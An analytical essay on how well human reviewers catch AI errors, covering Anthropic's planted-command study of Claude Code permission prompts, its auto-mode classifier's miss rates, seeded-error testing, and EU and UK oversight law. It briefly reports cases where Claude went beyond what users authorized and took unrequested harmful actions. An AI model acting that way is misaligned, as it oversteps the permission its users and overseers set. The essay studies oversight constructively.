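According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a study environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Approving the prompt did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

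Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The standard error is √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, so the other figures in this table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
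|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

These testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode (bottom row). Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

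People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain this, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the commands at random. If it didn't, people who click through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often. Research on baggage screening suggests that workload matters. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners' hit rates fell over sessions of up to an hour only when they had to inspect many images per minute.

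The 13.6% may be too low for developers working on their own projects, because the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a test environment was disposable. But knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual.

The study also doesn't show how many testers deferred. Some may have read the command and not recognized the danger, like Carl, the imaginary reviewer who checks everything but lacks the skill. To distinguish deference from lack of skill, Anthropic would have had to show similar testers the same commands and ask whether each was dangerous.

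Experts can also do badly when AI advice is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which a computer system was set up to give wrong assessments of some breast X-rays. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. The low rate among Anthropic's testers is therefore not surprising, although their task was very different.

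### What follows for permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of deference. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse something, but they may only want the work done differently. Nobody has reported how often users would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Anthropic could find out by planting such steps, as it did with the commands.

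Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it chose the comparison. The planted commands may also have been easier for its classifier than real ones. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%, and the classifier may have improved since then. Even a 30% miss rate would be far below the testers' 86%.

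Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison supports the experiment's result only weakly.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. It still advises users to review Claude's actions when the stakes are high, such as changes to the systems a business runs on. This division of labor is sensible, but it depends on people paying more attention when they know the stakes are high and have fewer prompts to read. The study offers no evidence that they review high-stakes commands any better.

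One could also conclude that the prompts are badly designed, rather than that people can't review commands. Anthropic says the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The automated check could instead select which commands people see. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, and the check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and, as in Anthropic's earlier tests, 0.4% of the harmless ones. A person would then receive about 18 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. Nearly a third of the commands they see would be dangerous instead of 0.2%, so the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker.

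About two dangerous commands would still get through without human review, but people who reviewed all 10,000 commands and caught errors at the testers' rate would miss about 17. Auto mode works somewhat differently, because Claude usually looks for a safer method when a command is blocked. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### How many seeded errors one reviewer needs

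Each of Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command, which was enough to estimate the group's catch rate but not any individual's. An employer who wants to assess one person needs many more test cases. This table shows the 95% interval for a reviewer who catches 80% of the seeded errors, and how long the test takes if the reviewer handles 1,000 outputs a month and 2% of them contain a seeded error.

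| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56–94% | 1 month |
| 50 | 40 | 66–90% | 2.5 months |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 5 months |
| 500 | 400 | 76–83% | 25 months |

After a month, the employer can't tell whether this person catches nearly all errors or little more than half. But a month is long enough to identify someone who approves everything, because if a reviewer catches none of 20 seeded errors, the interval for their catch rate runs from 0 to 17%.

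Monthly pass marks would produce false positives. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% catches 11 or fewer of 20 planted errors about once in 100 months. Among 200 such reviewers, about two would score that low in a typical month, and about 23 would at least once in a year. The same look-elsewhere effect makes a single high z-score unreliable in a large chess tournament.

These intervals assume that all seeded errors are equally hard, which they won't be. Buser and colleagues studied airport screening, where difficulty also varies, and measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' hit rates that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 to 189 TIP events per screener in six months. For decisions that affect a person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and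 ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required 357 to 728 events, and no screener had seen that many in the last six months of the data.

The required number grew because the average hit rate rose, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. The airport replaced at least 10% of the stored threats each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether screeners had become more skilled or had grown familiar with the stored threats. They advise replacing the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger had already recommended a large, representative library and pooled data.

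An employer with a few reviewers could fairly use planted errors to assess the review process as a whole and to identify people who catch almost nothing. Ranking the remaining reviewers would take a year or more, and the AI and the reviewers would probably change during that time.

### Judging before the AI answers

In judgment-first review, the reviewer examines the case and records an answer before seeing the AI's, then records a final decision. The first answer provides the unaided baseline that most employers lack. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of medical research, recommends keeping records of the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Comparing them shows when the AI corrected a person and when it led them to abandon a right answer.

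Suppose a reviewer judges 200 cases this way, and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. The reviewer's first answer is right in 12 of those 20, and they keep it in 9 of those 12. Their baseline on the AI's errors is 60% and their catch rate is 45%. Under the earlier formula for deference, they let through a quarter of the errors they could have caught. They probably lacked the skill or information to catch the other eight, because they got those cases wrong before seeing the AI's answer.

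Somebody still has to know which answers are right. Seeded errors solve this, so the two methods work well together.

Researchers had also hoped that judging first would make people less likely to accept wrong advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

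The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it steadily worse. It was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0% in later blocks. The physicians' accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, although the unaided answers of those who judged each case before seeing the advice didn't get significantly worse. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so the 58% accuracy there is also the catch rate.

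The results gave no evidence that judging first helped. In the last block, physicians who had done so caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be chance. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

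Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly accurate system made the physicians doubt themselves. The setup was extreme, since a diagnostic AI that is wrong every time is unlikely to stay in use, and the last block also paired sounds with mismatched pictures. Still, the result is a good reason to use judgment-first review to measure deference rather than to correct it. The researchers also argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, are better placed than individual doctors to notice a failing system.

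Judging first may also take longer. In the randomized trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave the first opinion averaged 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six participants in the group told to judge first didn't follow the instructions. Without them, the group's average was 723 seconds, 15% longer than when the AI went first. But this second comparison wasn't planned in advance, and excluding the six may also have removed people who work quickly.

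The added time could be much greater for work where checking an answer is normally quicker than producing one. An employer could reduce it by initially hiding the AI's answer in only a random 5% of cases, or 20 cases in a 400-item day. Reviewers would know which cases these were and might try harder on them, making the baseline too high and the estimated deference too large. They could also enter a careless guess just to see the AI's answer. If many first answers take two seconds and are no better than chance, they don't measure the reviewers' ability.

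### Planting errors without causing harm

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson airport saw what looked like a bomb on the X-ray screen. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that it was a TIP image, but the software failed to display the words "This is a test". Staff searched the bags, couldn't find the device and evacuated the airport. AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown* reported that security checkpoints closed for two hours and at least 120 flights were affected.

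The screener did her job correctly, and the harm came from a test that nobody could identify as one. When people review AI outputs, the greater danger is usually that they approve the planted error. A false refusal of an insurance claim could then reach a patient, or a planted security flaw could end up in working software. The test is safest when approval has no effect, as in Anthropic's study. If the employer has to use realistic documents, it can invent the entire case so that no real person is waiting for the decision.

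The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence mainly for the city's police, has done this on a large scale. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality division submits fake cases alongside real ones, with made-up suspects, real street addresses and standard police packaging. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 fake cases, and analysts recognized only 51 as tests, a much better record of realism than TIP's.

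The laboratory also keeps its fake cases out of real investigations. Staff volunteers supply the fingerprints under false names, and the cases involve only property and other nonviolent crimes because examiners search prints from those crimes in a local database, not in state or national ones. An internal list of DNA profiles keeps the test samples out of the national database. An employer who plants errors needs similar barriers, particularly if reviewers' decisions are used in statistics or to train the next version of the AI.

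Blind tests are worth this trouble because people behave differently when they recognize a test. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that announced tests may inflate accuracy, partly for this reason. But hiding the whole program from reviewers would be hard to justify and probably wouldn't work for long. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they thought radiologists in a real clinic couldn't be deceived. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study also knew that TIP was measuring them. An employer can likewise tell reviewers that some outputs are fake, and how it will use the results, without revealing which ones.

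Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may dismiss a real problem as another test. Similarly, Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who usually sees only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no test image. Reviewers should therefore report every suspected error in the same way and let someone outside the team identify the tests. That person has to be reachable whenever reviewers are working, so that an alarm about a fake doesn't spread as it did in Atlanta.

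## What law requires and how a finding about a reviewer could be reached

The main EU and UK rules on human oversight require a person who is present, competent and able to change the outcome. None of them requires an organization to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Ana, the imaginary reviewer who judges only a fifth of the outputs and spots 80% of the errors in those, could meet all the conditions while letting 84% of all errors through.

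### What the EU's AI Act asks for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. This awareness may not help much. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the computer scientist Mohamed Chahine Ghanem (2026) cites research in which automation bias affected experts as well as novices and persisted despite training and instruction.

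For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It sets no minimum accuracy for these reviewers. Two reviewers who each caught 16% of false matches would together catch 29% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they missed the same difficult ones.

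Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to oversight actually do it.

Article 15 of the Act requires makers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, which would give an employer a first estimate of how many errors its reviewers should find. A court might read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring similar figures for the reviewers, but Article 14 sets no measure or threshold.

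Organizations must also keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. After the French ruling on Amazon's 31-day records, an employer shouldn't assume that this logging rule lets it keep review times for named people that long.

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July by the European Parliament and Council, postponed them because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff, so companies no longer have to guarantee anyone's level of AI literacy. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

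### When a person's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. A company can stay outside the article by having a person make the decision, so enforcing it requires a way to recognize a person who only signs what the system produced. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 under which the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

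The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate whether people will repay a loan. A woman challenged her score after her bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

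This is a kind of agreement rate. It is good evidence of how far the score determined what happened to the applicant, which is what the court was asking, though it is poor evidence of deference.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court ordered Ola to explain how it used automated scores, including one for the probability of fraud.

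Of these rules and rulings, the Uber decision comes closest to requiring proof of oversight, because the company had to show what its reviewers did. But the missing evidence was about who the reviewers were and how they worked, not how often they were right. A company could hire qualified reviewers, have them phone every driver, and still not know whether they would notice a mistaken fraud alert.

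The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rules prohibited most automated decisions, while the new ones, in effect since 5 February 2026, generally allow them with safeguards. The safeguards apply to significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". In *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the law firm Travers Smith distinguishes a person who reviews the decision and has discretion to alter it from one who rubber-stamps it.

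The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO also talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight.

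The UK's more permissive approach, which allows most automated decisions with safeguards, may reduce companies' incentive to add a token reviewer. That incentive is strong where the law prohibits most such decisions, because a company gains more by pretending that a person decided.

### Signs of effective review that someone could measure

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further than the law. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it says standard measures of how well human oversight performs are urgently needed. It recommends regular external audits of how far people depend on a system. It also suggests having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, and describes the fictional threats that airports show their screeners as an example of how to keep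 reviewers alert.

The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says only that this raises questions about their independence, and an agreement rate alone can't answer those questions. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organizations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to design their safeguards accordingly.

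*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The result can differ greatly from a catch rate. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors that cost $10 each and five that cost $10,000 each. A reviewer who catches 45 of the $10 errors and none of the $10,000 errors has a catch rate of 82% but prevents less than 1% of the damage. An employer who plants errors should therefore include some costly ones and report the results for those separately.

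Ghanem's paper on AI in software security pairs each condition of effective review with something an organization can check. This table paraphrases his list.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors when working without the AI |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields |
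| Judgment before the AI's verdict | Share of decisions with a recorded first judgment, and how often it differs from the AI's |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time, and rejection rate compared with the AI's measured error rate |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the system | Time needed to halt it in drills |

This is much more useful than an organizational chart, because several of the indicators would expose a reviewer who approves everything. But Ghanem reports no experiments, and some of the indicators need more care than he gives them. For example, he writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, even a diligent reviewer who spots 80% of its errors has a 67% chance of finding none in the first 100 outputs. A record without rejections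 looks suspicious only after about 1,000 outputs, when that chance has fallen to about 2%.

Ghanem also proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A reviewer who misses 50% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2.5. He would take this as a sign that the reviewer and the AI fail in the same places. He predicts higher ratios when reviewers see the AI's verdict before reaching their own.

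Nobody has tested that prediction, and a high ratio may have a simpler cause. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study would have a ratio of more than 2 on their later results, although no machine had advised them that the bags were safe. The projected threats were probably easier to find than those in the covert tests. The ratio is therefore a good check on whether planted errors are realistic, but weak evidence about the reviewer.

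### A screen, a test and a hearing

An employer could combine indicators like these as chess bodies do, by running a quick screen on everyone, fully testing the outliers and having a panel weigh all the evidence. The following example uses invented numbers and does not describe existing practice.

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers and 30 of them defer on most outputs. It screens the logs for approvals too fast for anyone to have read the output and decisions made without opening a file the reviewer needed. The screen flags 80% of the deferring reviewers and 10% of the others.

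| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Not deferring | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| **Total** | **31** | **69** | **100** |

Of the 31 people flagged, 24 (77%) are deferring. That is far below the 99% or more that FIDE wants before it convicts a chess player. If only 5% of reviewers deferred, just 30% of the people flagged by the same screen would be deferring. The company doesn't know the base rate when it starts, so a flag should lead only to a closer look.

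In the second stage, the company plants 20 errors in each flagged reviewer's normal work over the next month. It decides in advance that anyone who catches ten or fewer fails. Suppose the deferring reviewers catch 20% of errors on average. Of the other seven, five are quick, skilled readers who catch 80%, and two check everything but don't know the subject well enough, so they also catch 20%.

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about once in 385 tests, and one who catches 20% would almost never pass. The five skilled readers would therefore probably pass and the other 26 fail. Of those 26, 24 (92%) are deferring. Testing everyone who failed for an unaided baseline should then identify the two who need training, along with anyone who both defers and lacks the skill.

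The test has to use new work. Searching old records for each person's worst month would repeat the mistake of accusers who pick out a chess player's best tournament. The company should also plant errors for some randomly chosen reviewers who were not flagged. In this example, six of those 69 are deferring, and testing a sample of the 69 is the only way to find out how many the screen misses. Including unflagged reviewers also means that being tested doesn't mark someone as a suspect.

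The third stage is a hearing. The reviewer sees the review times, the errors they missed and the results of colleagues with the same queue, and can dispute any of it. They might argue that a planted error was unrealistic, or that they had already read an output that seems to have taken them five seconds. The panel needs somebody who does the same work, and it shouldn't include the manager who set the team's targets. It should look at the conditions of the work as closely as at the person:

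- **Workload.** The queue may be too long for anyone to read every output.
- **Training.** The EDPS cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. A reviewer who has only ever seen correct outputs may not know what a wrong one looks like.
- **Interface.** Approving may take one click and rejecting a page of written reasons. The EDPS warns that even the colors on a screen can encourage people to accept a decision too quickly.
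- **Information.** Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that companies that build on another firm's model may not get the technical details they need, which can make it hard for their customers to oversee the result.
- **Authority.** Poland once used a program to sort unemployed people into categories, and its job advisers could formally override it. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

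The company also has a legal reason to hold a proper hearing. If it automatically suspended reviewers flagged by a screen, it would be making an automated decision about them, much as Uber did with its drivers. If the screen is itself an AI system, it will count as high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Somebody would then have to oversee the screen as well.

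### Who should answer for deference

A reviewer who approves AI outputs without reading them may, unlike a chess cheat, be doing what the employer's targets reward. The right response to a finding that a reviewer deferred to the AI therefore depends on why they did.

| What the panel finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The whole team approves too fast and misses most errors | Smaller queues, or less reliance on human review |
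| The reviewer misses the same errors without the AI | Training or different work |
| Managers reverse or discourage rejections | Give reviewers real authority |
| The reviewer does well alone but defers, while colleagues with the same queue don't | A private conversation, support and a later retest |
| The reviewer recorded checks that they never made | Disciplinary action |

The EDPS gives an example of an employer causing reviewers to defer to an automated system. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt program matched tax records against welfare claims and sent people debt notices, many of them wrong. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets put the number issued ahead of accuracy. If those employees had been disciplined and replaced, their replacements would have faced the same targets.

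The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

There is still a serious case for holding individual reviewers accountable. If a heavy workload always excused deference, reviewers would have little reason to complain about the workload, and everyone could blame the process. Ghanem argues that people make decisions differently when they expect to have to justify them. A signature also indicates to others that someone has checked. When a doctor signs an insurer's refusal of a claim, the patient is entitled to assume that the doctor looked at the claim. A doctor with too many claims to check has a reason to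 refuse to sign rather than sign anyway.

Workload is not always the cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from acting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention. The driver and the company can both be at fault.

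Ghanem wants a named person to answer for the results, but he places most of the responsibility on an "accountable owner" who decides what the AI may do unsupervised and accepts the remaining risk. This seems the better arrangement, because it keeps the incentive of accountability and gives it to somebody who can shorten the queue. Reviewers should still answer for what they control. They can report that they don't have enough time and refuse to record checks they haven't made. For that to be fair, the employer must not penalize them for reporting a lack of time.

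Comparing a reviewer's results with those of colleagues helps to divide responsibility between the reviewer and the owner. If 38 of 40 reviewers with the same queue catch about 70% of planted errors and two catch 15%, the workload doesn't fully explain the two low results, and the panel should ask those reviewers why. If all 40 catch 15%, the owner has to explain.
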